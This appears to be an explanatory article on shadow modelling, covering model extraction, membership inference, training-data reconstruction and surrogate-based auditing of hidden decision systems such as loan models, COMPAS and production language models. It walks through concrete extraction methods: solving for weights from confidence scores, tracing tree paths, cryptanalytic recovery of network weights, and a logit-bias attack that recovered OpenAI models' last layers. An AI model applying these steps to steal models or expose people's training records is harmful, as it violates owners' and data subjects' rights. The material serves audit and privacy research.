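# Shadow modelling: copying hidden decision algorithms and recovering their training data

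## Surrogates, shadow models and what each can reveal

Shadow modelling is a set of techniques for studying a machine-learning model from the outside by training other models and comparing their behaviour with it. The model being studied, called the target model, usually belongs to somebody else, such as a bank, a hospital or a software company, and the outsider sees only its answers. With enough of these answers, an outsider can train a close copy of the model. A different procedure lets the outsider judge whether the owner used a particular person's record to build the model, and sometimes recover part of that record. People who want to steal a model and people who want to hold its owner to account use much the same methods.

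### Models, training data and overfitting

A trained model is a function that takes in facts about a case and returns a prediction. A lender might use one to decide on loans, with inputs such as an applicant's income, debts and years in the current job, and an output of "approve" or "decline". To build the model, the lender gathers training data, in this case records of past loans, each marked repaid or defaulted. It then runs a training algorithm, instead of writing the rule by hand, to adjust the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until the predictions fit those outcomes.

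Many models return an answer along with confidence scores, which are the probabilities the model gives to each possible answer. For one applicant, the lender's model might give 0.83 to "will repay" and 0.17 to "will default", and the lender approves everyone whose "will repay" score is above some cut-off.

Training adjusts a model to do well on its training records, and it can do so partly by learning quirks that don't hold for other records. A model that does this overfits, meaning it does better on its training records than on new records of the same kind. The size of this gap varies widely. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) used a prediction service that Google sold at the time to train a model on 10,000 shopping histories. The model sorted shoppers into 100 styles, correctly classifying 99.9% of those in its training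 data and about 66% of the others. A second Google model, which predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, was right for 84.8% of its training records and 84.2% of the others, so it hardly overfitted.

An outsider can exploit that gap. When Shokri and colleagues tried to pick out training records from the models' answers alone, 93.5% of the shoppers they flagged were in the training data. For the census model the figure was 50.3%, against 50% for guessing. Overfitting does not explain everything, though. An Amazon model for the same shopping task overfitted more than Google's (100% against 50.4%) but leaked less, which Shokri and colleagues attributed to the type and structure of the model. The number of possible answers also seemed to matter. With shoppers sorted into two styles instead of 100, the attack did no better than chance, but the overfitting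 had nearly vanished too, so it is hard to separate the two causes. A yes-or-no model like the lender's is a hard target for this kind of test because it gives an outsider only one number per query, since the second score is always one minus the first.

### Two stand-ins for one model

Suppose a journalist suspects that the lender turns down people from certain postcodes. She runs a few thousand varied applications through its online eligibility checker and trains a model on the applications and the answers. Her model is a surrogate. It learns from the lender's decisions, right or wrong, so if the lender's model is unfair to night-shift workers, a good surrogate will be unfair to them too. She judges it by its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the target on applications she kept out of the training. She can choose its internal design, since according to the survey *I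 Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), the copy only has to take the same format of input and return the same kind of output as the target.

Suppose a former customer, Maria Ortega, wants to know whether the lender trained the model on her old loan. A surrogate copies the lender's rule, so it would tell her very little about this. She needs to know how a model's scores differ between records it was trained on and other records, and the lender won't tell her which records it used. So an investigator working for her collects other loan records with their real outcomes, splits them at random, and trains a model on one half. This is a shadow model. Its parameters differ from those of the lender's model, but he knows which records went into it. He might find that its average confidence is 0.95 on repaid loans from the training half and 0.86 on repaid loans from the other half. After training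 several such models, he can compare the score the lender's model gives Ortega's loan with the pattern he has found.

The investigator also knows what went into a surrogate, but a surrogate is trained on the outputs of the lender's model. A shadow model is trained on the actual loan outcomes, as the lender's model was.

Shokri and colleagues invented the shadow-training technique, which relies on their observation that similar models trained in the same way on similar data behave alike. They mostly used between 10 and 100 shadow models per data set and trained them without any records from the target's training data. When they did not know the target's design, they trained the shadow models with the same cloud service that had built the target. Later attacks can need more shadow models. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites one that trains 256, and treats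 the amount of computation required as the technique's main practical weakness.

Published work does not consistently distinguish "surrogate" from "shadow model". *SAFE ML* (2019) lists "shadow model" among several names for a model that mimics a black box, along with "proxy model", "metamodel" and "emulator". Conversely, *Gotcha! This Model Uses My Code!* (2023), a study of models trained on program code, uses "surrogate" for a model that is trained without any access to the target's outputs and used to show how members of a training set differ from non-members. The glossary of the US standards agency, NIST (2025), first describes a "shadow model" as one that "imitates the behavior of the target model", which would also fit a surrogate, and adds only in the next sentence that the investigator knows the shadow model's training data.

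Some of this confusion arises because the techniques overlap. The attack in *ML-Leaks* (2018) assumes a shadow model with the same algorithm and settings as the target, and one suggested way to meet that assumption is to copy the target first. Shokri and colleagues tried using the target to generate shadow training data, altering random records until the target classified them with confidence. Each synthetic record took about 156 queries.

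### Three questions about a target

An outsider who wants to know a target model's rule can try to recover its parameters or behaviour from its answers. This is called model extraction, and it usually produces a surrogate. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) distinguishes two motives for it, theft and reconnaissance, which call for different copies. A rival lender wants a model that predicts repayment well and would accept one that does so better than the original, while a journalist investigating the model needs a copy that makes the same mistakes.

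Or the outsider may want to know who was in the training data. Membership inference means deciding whether a given record is a member, meaning that the developer trained on it, or a non-member. The investigator must already hold the record, but membership can still reveal something sensitive about the person. Shokri and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the clinical records of people with a certain disease, where learning that a patient is a member reveals the diagnosis. A lender that trained a debt-collection model only on customers in arrears would create the same problem.

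Reconstruction means recovering all or part of the content of a training record. In a partial reconstruction, an outsider who already has a person's other details fills in one sensitive field. NIST also counts attempts to learn something about the training data as a whole, such as the share of records with a sensitive attribute, as privacy attacks.

Extraction exposes a company's secret, while membership inference and reconstruction expose the people in its files. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) make this distinction in *SoK*, a survey of 25 attack studies, but still include extraction, partly because a stolen copy can help with the other two attacks. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, found that certain models contain training records in their parameters, so extracting the model also reveals significant information about those records.

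### Who is asking, and what they can see

How far any of this goes depends on what the outsider can get out of the target.

| Level of access | What it means at the lender | Who tends to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Past decisions only | A file of old applications and the verdicts on them, with no way to submit new ones | Journalists, researchers |
| Labels | "Approve" or "decline" for any application the outsider submits | Customers, competitors, fraudsters |
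| Confidence scores | The probability behind each verdict | Users of some paid prediction services |
| Full parameters | The model itself, to run and take apart | The developer, sometimes an auditor |

Black-box access covers the two middle rows: the outsider can send inputs and see outputs, but cannot see the parameters or the training data.

Past decisions are the poorest material for building a surrogate, but they are often all that is available. The news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, a proprietary score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, with data obtained through a public records request to Broward County, Florida, not from the company that made the score. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) trained a surrogate on those data without querying COMPAS. Investigators who work this way cannot choose the test cases and may lack some of the inputs.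 Tan and colleagues devised a statistical check for missing inputs, which indicated that the ProPublica data probably lacked at least one that COMPAS used.

Four of the five commercial and open-source services that Tramèr and colleagues compared in 2016 returned confidence scores. Many commercial language-model services now return less, as *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) points out, so an attack that relies on scores may not work against them.

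The term "black-box" can also cover services that reveal very different amounts of information. Some explain each answer, for instance by telling a declined applicant what change would have led to approval, and Oksuz and colleagues object that papers use the same word for these services as for those that return only a yes or no. In one experiment they recount, researchers copied a recogniser of handwritten digits to 95% accuracy with 10 queries when the target also returned its gradients (how the output shifts with a small change in each part of the input). With labels alone, they needed 1,000 queries to reach the same accuracy.

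The highest level of access is to the model's full parameters, which give an attacker the decision rule itself. But they add little to membership inference, according to *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026), because the best strategy depends mainly on the model's loss, a measure of its error on the record. An outsider who sees the confidence scores and knows the true answer can calculate the loss without the parameters. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, consider "white-box" access realistic only for developers testing their own systems. However, their definition includes the entire training set, which already shows whose records were used.

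Tramèr and colleagues name three motives for attackers to copy a model. A competitor or heavy user does it to stop paying for queries, a fraudster or spammer copies a detector to practise against it, and a snoop copies a model as a first step towards recovering its training data.

Auditors make up the other large group. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, divide them into a company's own staff, firms that the company hires, and third parties such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, who may audit without ever telling the company. They argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access, which they compare to crash-testing a car without being able to inspect each part. The same training data or training procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, so they reason that only tests on the finished model yield evidence about the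 system in use. Such tests cannot reveal what the developers intended, which matters where intent is legally relevant. Finally, developers run membership attacks on their own models before release to measure how much those models leak.

### Learning about everyone and learning about a member

An outsider can learn something private about a person from a model that hasn't leaked anything. This apparent contradiction has caused disputes.

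In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database should reveal nothing about an individual that one could not learn without it. Dwork, in *Differential Privacy*, proved that a general version of this goal is impossible and that a database can threaten the privacy even of someone who is not in it. Shokri and colleagues explain why with a medical example. Suppose a model trained on patient records reveals a strong link between a visible trait and a genetic predisposition to a disease. Anyone who sees a stranger with the trait can then infer something about the stranger's genome, even if the stranger was not in the study and the model's creators do not know the stranger exists. The creators cannot prevent this by protecting their records better, because a useful model finds patterns that hold beyond its training data.

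Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, defended the same distinction in an argument over the US census. A group of researchers had shown that they could still predict voters' ethnicity from surname and address after the Census Bureau added its new privacy protection, and concluded that the protection might be inadequate. Bun and colleagues replied that the prediction resembles telling a 40-year-old smoker that he has a raised risk of cancer, a link that medical researchers established before he was born, without his records. If the voter moves to another neighbourhood, the predicted ethnicity may change, because the prediction is about names and places rather than anyone's individual census form.

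The alternative is to ask what difference a person's own record makes. Dwork's differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a model reveals, builds on this comparison. Shokri and colleagues also use it to measure how much more a model reveals about the people in its training data than about anyone else in the population.

A surrogate might show that the lender's model gives lower scores to applicants with less than a year in their job. Anyone who knows that Maria Ortega started hers eight months ago can then guess how a new application from her would fare, and the guess would be just as good if she had never borrowed money. If the lender's model is unusually confident about the exact details of her old loan, as shadow models are about their own training records, that is evidence that her record was in its training data.

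Population-level inference can still cause harm. Someone who loses an insurance policy because of a visible trait has a grievance, no matter whose data established the link. But withholding their own record would not have helped them, so the remedy probably has to be rules on how companies may use predictions. The distinction can also be used to check claims about reconstruction. If an attack uses the lender's model to guess people's incomes, it has exposed training records only to the extent that its guesses are more accurate for people in the training data than for similar people outside it.

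## Copying a hidden model from its answers

An outsider who can send inputs to a model and read its answers can copy it in two ways. One is to treat the answers as equations and solve them for the model's parameters, which can produce an exact copy. This works well on small, simple models but quickly needs far more resources on deep ones. The other is to train a surrogate model on the answers, which produces an approximate copy. This works on almost any kind of model, but measuring how good the copy is takes some care.

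### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no decisions such as loans, is the easiest model to copy exactly. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the intercept, and squeezes the total t into a probability p:

t = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Anyone who knows p can undo the squeezing with t = ln(p / (1 − p)). Each confidence score therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and intercept. A model with d inputs has d weights and one intercept, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them, provided none of the resulting equations follows from the others. With two inputs, the three test points must not lie on one line.

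Suppose the lender's model uses two inputs, and an outsider asks about three invented applicants. The applicant at (0, 0) gets a score of 0.119. Since ln(0.119 / 0.881) is −2, the intercept b is −2. The applicant at (1, 0) gets 0.269, which converts to −1, so w₁ is 1. The applicant at (0, 1) gets 0.5, which converts to 0, so w₂ is 2. The outsider now has the whole model and can check it with a fourth query. At (1, 1) the total is −2 + 1 + 2 = 1, so the lender should return 0.731.

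The number of queries needed to copy the model is the same whether the lender trained it on a thousand loans or ten million. When Tramèr and colleagues tried this on a range of models with two possible answers, they needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than a billionth. At Google's 2016 prices, the queries would have cost less than ten cents.

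When a model chooses among more than two answers, the equations are no longer linear, so the outsider has to search for the weights that best fit the answers. For multi-answer logistic regression, the search reliably finds them, and about one query per parameter was enough. A neural network with 2,225 parameters was harder to copy because the search can settle on weights that fit fairly well but aren't the right ones. With 2,225 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 98.7% of test records, and with 11,125 queries, on 99.96%.

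Tramèr and colleagues then moved to live services. On Amazon and BigML, a company that let customers charge each other for predictions, they made copies that matched the originals on every input they tested, using between 278 and 4,013 queries per model. They had trained the target models in their own accounts, so they knew more about them than a stranger might. Even so, Amazon's documentation was incomplete. Its service sorted numbers such as age into ranges before applying the weights, and the researchers found the edges of the ranges by varying one input and watching for jumps in the score. Copying an Amazon model that predicted income from census data took 1,485 queries and cost about 15 cents. These services are now ten years old, but the same algebra can still copy a simple model that returns precise scores.

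### Tracing a decision tree

A decision tree sorts applicants with a series of questions ("Is the income above 25,000?") until each one reaches an end point, called a leaf, which has an answer and a score. A tree has no formula to solve, but everyone who reaches the same leaf gets exactly the same score, so a distinctive score such as 0.8137 identifies that leaf.

The path-finding method of Tramèr and colleagues exploits this. The outsider begins with one applicant, say with an income of 30,000, debts of 5,000 and a rented home, and notes the score. The outsider then changes only the income, first to the lowest possible value and then to the highest. If the score changes, the outsider finds the cut-off by repeatedly halving the interval. The outsider does the same for debts and tries each type of housing in turn. This gives the exact conditions for reaching the first leaf. Any altered applicant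 who received a new score belongs to an unexplored leaf, and the outsider repeats the process from there. When no new scores appear, the outsider has reconstructed the whole tree.

BigML made its decision trees easier to copy by accepting forms with blanks. When the tree reached a question about a blank input, the service stopped and returned the score at that point, along with the name of the missing input. An outsider could therefore start from an empty form and uncover the tree from the top down. This cut the number of queries from 1,722 to 1,150 for a 26-leaf credit-risk tree, and from 101,057 to 29,609 for a 318-leaf tree trained on tax records.

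The method works less well when different leaves share a score. One tree, trained on a survey about how Americans like their steak, had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct answer-and-score pairs. The copy matched it on 92% of test records when every query had to be complete, and on all of them when queries could leave fields blank.

### When only the label comes back

Suppose the lender returns only "approve" or "decline", with the cut-off at 0.5. In the two-input example, the decision flips where the total is zero, along the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 2. An outsider who starts with both inputs at zero sees the answer flip at 2 when raising only the first, and at 1 when raising only the second. Those two points determine the line, and therefore the ratios between the intercept and the weights.

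Decisions alone don't reveal the scale of a linear model's intercept and weights. A model with intercept −4 and weights 2 and 4 makes the same decisions about everybody as one with intercept −2 and weights 1 and 2. This doesn't matter to an outsider who only wants to predict decisions. The bigger drawback is the number of queries needed. Finding one point where the decision flips, to within a millionth of the input's range, takes about 20 queries because each query halves the interval. A single precise score would give an equation for the intercept and weights in one query.

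In 2005, Lowd and Meek published an attack, aimed at spam filters, that copies a model from its labels alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that it needed about 2,050 queries on average for their models with two possible answers, 50 times as many as equation-solving. For neural networks and models with more than two possible answers, label-only copying took up to 100 times as many queries as equation-solving. Tramèr and colleagues did not test label-only copying on decision trees.

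### Where a neural network bends

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units called neurons. In the kind that researchers have attacked most, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and adds a constant called a bias. The neuron outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. The network behaves like a linear formula as long as no neuron switches between zero and positive output, and its output bends where one does.

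An outsider can work out a neuron's weights from the bend it causes in the network's output. Take a neuron that computes x₁ + 2x₂ − 2, and suppose the network multiplies its result by 5 before adding the contributions of other neurons. When the input crosses the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 2, the neuron switches on, and the slope of the output rises by 5 in the x₁ direction and by 10 in the x₂ direction. The outsider can measure these slopes by changing the input slightly and comparing outputs. The increases of 5 and 10 show that the weights are in the ratio 1 to 2, and the position of the bend gives the bias. The factor of 5 doesn't matter, because multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by a positive number and dividing the next layer's weights by the same number leaves every output unchanged.

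A neuron that computes 2 − x₁ − 2x₂, and so is on when the first one is off, would produce exactly the same jump. The outsider therefore recovers each neuron's weights except for their overall sign, then works out which side of the bend is the "on" side, for example by checking on which side small movements have more effect on later layers. Once the first layer is solved, the outsider can calculate its output for any input, treat those outputs as the inputs of a smaller network, and repeat the process on the second layer.

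Cryptographers study this problem because a network with secret weights is a bit like a cipher with a secret key. In the standard version, the attacker knows the number of layers and neurons, can submit any numbers as input, and sees the network's raw output to 64-bit precision. Few commercial services would allow this much access. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) is one attempt to drop the assumption that the attacker knows the number of layers and neurons.

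Even with those advantages, depth has been a serious obstacle. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues review earlier attempts in *Navigating the Deep* (2025). In 2020 Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extracted a network with 100,000 parameters in about three million queries and less than an hour of computing, but their method of finding the signs of the weights took exponentially longer as networks grew. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) removed that exponential growth and reported results for a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters. But its experiments started with the sizes of the weights already known and recovered only the signs. When other researchers tried to recover the sizes too, they got stuck after the third layer.

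Liu and colleagues traced the difficulty of extracting deep networks to two causes. In deep layers the attacker often has too few independent measurements to recover a neuron, and bends from later layers can be mistaken for bends in the layer under attack. After fixing both problems, they extracted tiny networks end to end, each with eight hidden layers of eight neurons. The copies' outputs were within 0.04% of the originals' on 73% of the input space.

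Extraction is harder still when the outsider sees only labels, because the bends in the network's output are hidden. But the border between two labels also bends wherever a neuron switches, and the directions of the border on either side of the bend carry information about that neuron's weights. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) gave the first attack that uses this information to recover, in theory, an equivalent network, though its computing time grew exponentially. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) gave an attack whose queries and computing time both grow polynomially, and described recovering nearly a million parameters from an image classifier with four hidden layers.

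That last figure needs a caveat, because in the experiments on trained networks, the step that finds the signs read the network's internal states directly, which no outsider could do (Ito, Miura and Todo, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, 2026). A later version of the work did run on labels alone, but on an artificial network that the researchers had built with conveniently regular weights. The proof also has a gap. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), by the same three researchers, shows that a single neuron that is almost always on can block the attack, because the chance of observing it switch off shrinks exponentially with depth. The paper proposes recovering such a neuron's weights from the next layer instead.

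Ito and colleagues then extracted trained deep networks from labels alone, apparently for the first time. Their new way of finding signs needs no extra queries. On the "on" side of a bend, the neuron contributes to the direction of the border, so over many bends that direction's alignment with the neuron's weights varies more than on the "off" side. Given exact values for everything else, 50 bends per neuron were enough to get 506 of 510 signs right in a network with 128 neurons per layer.

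The complete attack worked at a much smaller scale, on networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, trained to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. The smaller networks have about 13,500 parameters. The attack took between 5 billion and 106 billion queries, and at the $0.0001 per prediction that Amazon charged in 2016, the cheapest copy would have cost about $530,000. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of test inputs, but those inputs were random noise, so the figure doesn't directly show how often the two would agree on the images a user would send.

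*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) extends label-only extraction to convolutional networks, the type long used for images. In its tests on ordinary fully connected networks, however, the attack still relied on the true weights of the earlier layers, because the existing sign-finding method did not get all the signs right in the deep layers.

### One layer of a language model

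None of these attacks carries over to the language models behind commercial chatbots. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons. These models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words), which an outsider cannot change by a tiny amount. They also contain other kinds of neuron and many additional components, are far larger than any model copied by bend-hunting, and produce outputs with limited precision.

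So Carlini and colleagues ignored the bends and targeted only the last layer. A language model's last layer turns an internal list of perhaps a few thousand numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens. Because the scores are computed from far fewer numbers, they cannot all vary independently. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and an internal list of two numbers, and its scores are the first number, the second number and their sum. The third score will equal the sum of the first two in every output. An outsider who collects many outputs and counts how many are linearly independent will find two, which is the length of the internal list, called the model's width. The same calculation recovers the last layer's weights, up to a transformation that cannot be determined from the outputs alone.

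No production service returned scores for all 100,000 tokens, but OpenAI returned the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bonus to tokens of their choice. Carlini and colleagues added a large bonus to four tokens at a time and compared each with a fixed reference token, repeating this until they had covered the whole vocabulary. For less than $20, they recovered the last layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found their widths to be 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which they kept secret at OpenAI's request, and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries for one version and about $8,000 for another. OpenAI had given permission and confirmed the results. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

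This was the first time anyone had taken precise information from a deployed language model, but it is one layer out of many, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the next. Even finishing the last layer is expensive. A model's outputs all lie on the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse, and an outsider who worked out its shape would learn more about that layer. The number of outputs needed to do so grows with the square of the model's width, and the cost of collecting them grows faster than the cube of the width. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) estimate that cost at about $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and more than $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. By their rough extrapolation, calculating the ellipse from the outputs would then take thousands of years for the larger model.

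Since the services changed, outsiders have had to rely on estimates. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume a service that reveals only the probability of the token it produces. They use odd strings of characters as prompts, because the model's next token is then close to random, and repeat them until they have seen the same large set of tokens after many different prompts. This lets them do the independence count approximately. They estimate the number of layers from how long the model takes to respond to long prompts.

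On 32 openly available models that Ellis and colleagues ran themselves, their estimates of width were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. For models with at least three billion parameters, their estimates of depth and total size were off by roughly half. The method typically used about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. It also needs token probabilities, which may not be available. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still returning them, and only for a handful of models. Ellis and colleagues mention a cheaper method, from a 2026 paper by Li, that needs only text. It involves asking the model many obscure factual questions and estimating its size from how many answers it has memorised.

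### Copying by training

Most people who want to copy a model need only a surrogate that behaves like it, not its weights, and they can train one in a loop. Say the journalist investigating the lender starts with 500 applications and their verdicts. She trains her surrogate on 400 of them and tests it on the other 100, where it agrees with the lender 88 times. She then picks new applications, sends them to the lender, adds the answers to her training set, and trains and tests again. She repeats this until the agreement stops improving or she runs out of queries.

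With only 100 test applications, a result of 88% could easily be off by six percentage points in either direction. With 1,000, the margin shrinks to about two. The test applications should resemble the cases she cares about, because she will underrate her copy if she tests only on borderline applications and overrate it if she tests only on easy ones.

An outsider can copy a model with fewer queries by using earlier answers to choose the next query. Suppose a model approves everyone whose income is above some hidden threshold between 0 and 100,000. After 17 random queries, the gap between the highest declined income and the lowest approved one will typically be about 11,000. If the outsider instead asks about the middle of the remaining gap each time, 17 queries shrink it to less than 1. Active learning applies the same idea more generally. After each round, the outsider queries the cases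 that the current surrogate is least certain about, since those lie near the border between answers and do most to correct the surrogate.

Tramèr and colleagues tried active learning on target models that returned only labels. For two-answer linear models, it took an average of 827 queries to build surrogates that matched the target on more than 99% of test inputs, well under half of what the Lowd and Meek attack needed to run effectively. Active learning also beat random queries on models with several answers. It gave little benefit over random queries for neural networks, probably because a neural network's border is long and crooked, so an outsider who knows one stretch precisely still knows little about the rest. Copying these networks took 108,200 queries on average and reached about 99% agreement, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that this would be cheaper than paying for the service.

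The attacker also needs inputs to use as queries. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, groups attacks by the data that the attacker starts with. Some attackers have data from the same source as the target's training set. Others have different data on the same subject, or unrelated data, such as holiday photos used to copy a classifier of skin conditions. The last group has no real data and generates its queries. One common method is to train a second network, called a generator, to produce inputs on which the surrogate and the target disagree.

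Synthetic queries are easy to make for a model like the lender's, where an application is just a row of numbers. But random rows include impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The lender's model scores them anyway, so part of the surrogate's training goes to copying those scores. Random queries are still useful for finding errors in unusual parts of the model that realistic applications miss.

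### Distilling a language model

Distillation began as a way to shrink models. A developer trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a large one, the teacher, to get much of the teacher's ability in a model that costs less to run. Usually the same company owns both. Oliynyk and colleagues note that the method also works as an attack if the teacher is already trained and the student needs only the teacher's outputs.

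To copy a language model, the copier collects a large set of prompts, records the teacher's replies and trains the student to produce the same replies one token at a time. Given the prompt and the reply so far, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the student's parameters to raise the probability of the token that the teacher produced. If the service also returns the teacher's probabilities, the student can learn to match those too, and it learns more from each reply. Suppose the teacher finishes a sentence with "Canberra" 94% of the time and "Sydney" 6% of the time. One reply that includes probabilities gives both figures. With text alone, the copier would have to send the same prompt about 560 times to estimate the 6% with a typical error of one percentage point.

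The student usually starts as a pre-trained language model that already knows grammar and many facts, so it only has to learn the teacher's way of answering from the teacher's replies. But it does not acquire the teacher's parameters, and there is no particular reason to expect the two models to agree on kinds of prompt that the copier never sent.

Carlini and colleagues left open whether recovering weights threatens developers more than distillation already does. Competitors seem to have little reason to attempt weight recovery, given its cost and how little of a large model it recovers, and the public accusations in 2026 have been about distillation.

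### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity counts how often a surrogate matches the target, and accuracy counts how often it is right. Suppose the lender's model is right about 80 of 100 past loans, and three other models judge the same loans:

| Model | Right about the loan | Same answer as the lender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 80 | 96 |
| Rival model B | 85 | 75 |
| Model C | 80 | 60 |

A loan has only two possible outcomes, so when another model disagrees with the lender's, exactly one of them is right. Copy A disagrees on four loans and is right about two of them, so it is as accurate as the lender's model. Model B disagrees on 25 loans and is right about 15, so it would be better than copy A for deciding loans but worse for predicting the lender's decisions. Model C is as accurate as copy A but disagrees with the lender's model on 40 loans, so equal accuracy doesn't show that a model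 is a good copy.

High fidelity can mislead too. If a lender approves 90% of applicants, a copy that approves everyone has 90% fidelity despite having learned nothing. An investigator should at least check the surrogate's agreement on declined applications separately. Fidelity also depends on the inputs. Tramèr and colleagues measured it both on records like those in the training data and on random inputs. Their label-only copies of multi-answer models did better on the realistic records, probably because most of those lay far from any border. Carlini and colleagues use the word more strictly, for a copy that gives nearly the same output as the target on every valid input, which training on a sample of answers can't guarantee.

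Language models often pick their words partly at random, so even a perfect copy will sometimes disagree with the target. If the target answers a question "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, two separate runs of it agree only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and a perfect copy would also score 58% on that question. For a fair test, the tester has to measure how often the target agrees with itself and compare the copy's score against that rate.

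For attackers who want to evade a detector, a third measure matters more: transferability, the share of inputs built to fool the surrogate that also fool the target. It can be high even when fidelity is mediocre. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Papernot and colleagues in which surrogates that agreed with the target only about 80% of the time were good enough for evasion. A fraudster may therefore need far fewer queries than an auditor, who needs high fidelity.

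### Query budgets and unfair comparisons

The number of queries is the usual measure of how efficient an attack is, but comparing query counts can be misleading when attacks need different data and access. Suppose one attack reaches 90% fidelity after 10,000 queries, using the same kind of data as the target and receiving full confidence scores. Another reaches 85% after 50,000 queries, using unrelated pictures and receiving only labels. The second may well be the greater threat despite its worse figures, because far more people could carry it out.

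Oliynyk and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch is common. They collected 97 papers on stealing the behaviour of models and examined the 47 on image classifiers, the largest group. The papers differed in the data the attacker had, the outputs the attacker saw, whether the surrogate had the same design as the target, and the number of queries allowed, which sometimes exceeded a million. Only a small fraction of the attacks were comparable with one another. A quarter of the combinations of conditions had appeared in just one or two papers, and nobody had studied several others.

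Many papers also reported only some of the relevant measures, such as a surrogate's accuracy but not its fidelity. Few stated what they assumed the attacker knew, and some of those that did ran experiments that did not match. Oliynyk and colleagues had to infer most of the conditions from the descriptions of the experiments. They concluded that it is unclear which attacks are currently the best, which also makes it hard to judge defences. Work on other kinds of model, including language models, was too scattered for them to draw conclusions about how researchers evaluate it.

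They also noted that earlier work had overlooked whether the surrogate starts from a pre-trained model. If a copier takes a network already trained on millions of photographs and trains it further on 10,000 answers from the target, some of the copy's performance comes from the earlier training. Neither the query count nor a comparison with an attack that started from scratch shows how much. A fairer test would train the same starting network on the same 10,000 pictures with labels from another source, then measure how much closer the target's own answers bring it to the target.

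## Using a surrogate to find out how a decision system works

An auditor who wants to understand a lender's decisions needs a surrogate simple enough to read. A large neural network could match those decisions 96% of the time without explaining them, because the auditor could not read it either. The auditor also needs to compare the surrogate with data on defaults, since a lender that marks down people in new jobs may be right to do so if those people default more often.

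Tan and colleagues designed Distill-and-Compare, the query-free method they applied to COMPAS, around both needs.

### An additive copy

The surrogate in Distill-and-Compare is an additive model, which works out a contribution for each input and adds the contributions up:

g(y) = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is the prediction, h₀ is a constant, hᵢ(xᵢ) is the contribution of input i, and hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) is an extra contribution from inputs i and j together. If the model predicts a number, such as a score out of 500, g leaves it unchanged. If it predicts a probability, g undoes the squeezing used in logistic regression, giving the log-odds. Logistic regression is the simplest additive model, because every contribution plots as a straight line. Tan and colleagues let the contributions take any shape, building them from many short decision trees.

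To read the model, the auditor plots a curve of each input's contribution against its value. Suppose a copy of the lender's model predicts the risk of default and has a constant of −2.0. Renting adds 0.2, debts of 5,000 add 0.1, and having started a job eight months ago adds 0.9. The total is −0.8, which is a 31% risk. If the curve for time in the job falls to −0.3 by the fifth year, an otherwise identical applicant with five years in the job has a total of −2.0, or a 12% risk. The curve shows where along the scale time in the job matters, which a single importance score would not.

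*Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such curves pick up fine detail. The researchers trained a neural network on pneumonia records in which ranges chosen by medical experts replaced exact measurements such as breathing rate. They then trained an additive copy on the network's answers, but gave the copy the exact measurements. The copy's curves still had steps at the edges of the experts' ranges.

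An additive copy can mislead if it has no pair terms. Suppose the lender adds 2 to the log-odds only for applicants who both rent and are self-employed, and the four combinations of renting and self-employment are equally common. The closest copy without a pair term gives −0.5 to employed homeowners, 0.5 to employed renters and self-employed homeowners, and 1.5 to self-employed renters. It is off by 0.5 for every applicant, and an auditor would conclude that the lender penalises all renters. A pair term fixes this, but plots of pairs are harder to read, and a model with 16 inputs has 120 possible pairs.

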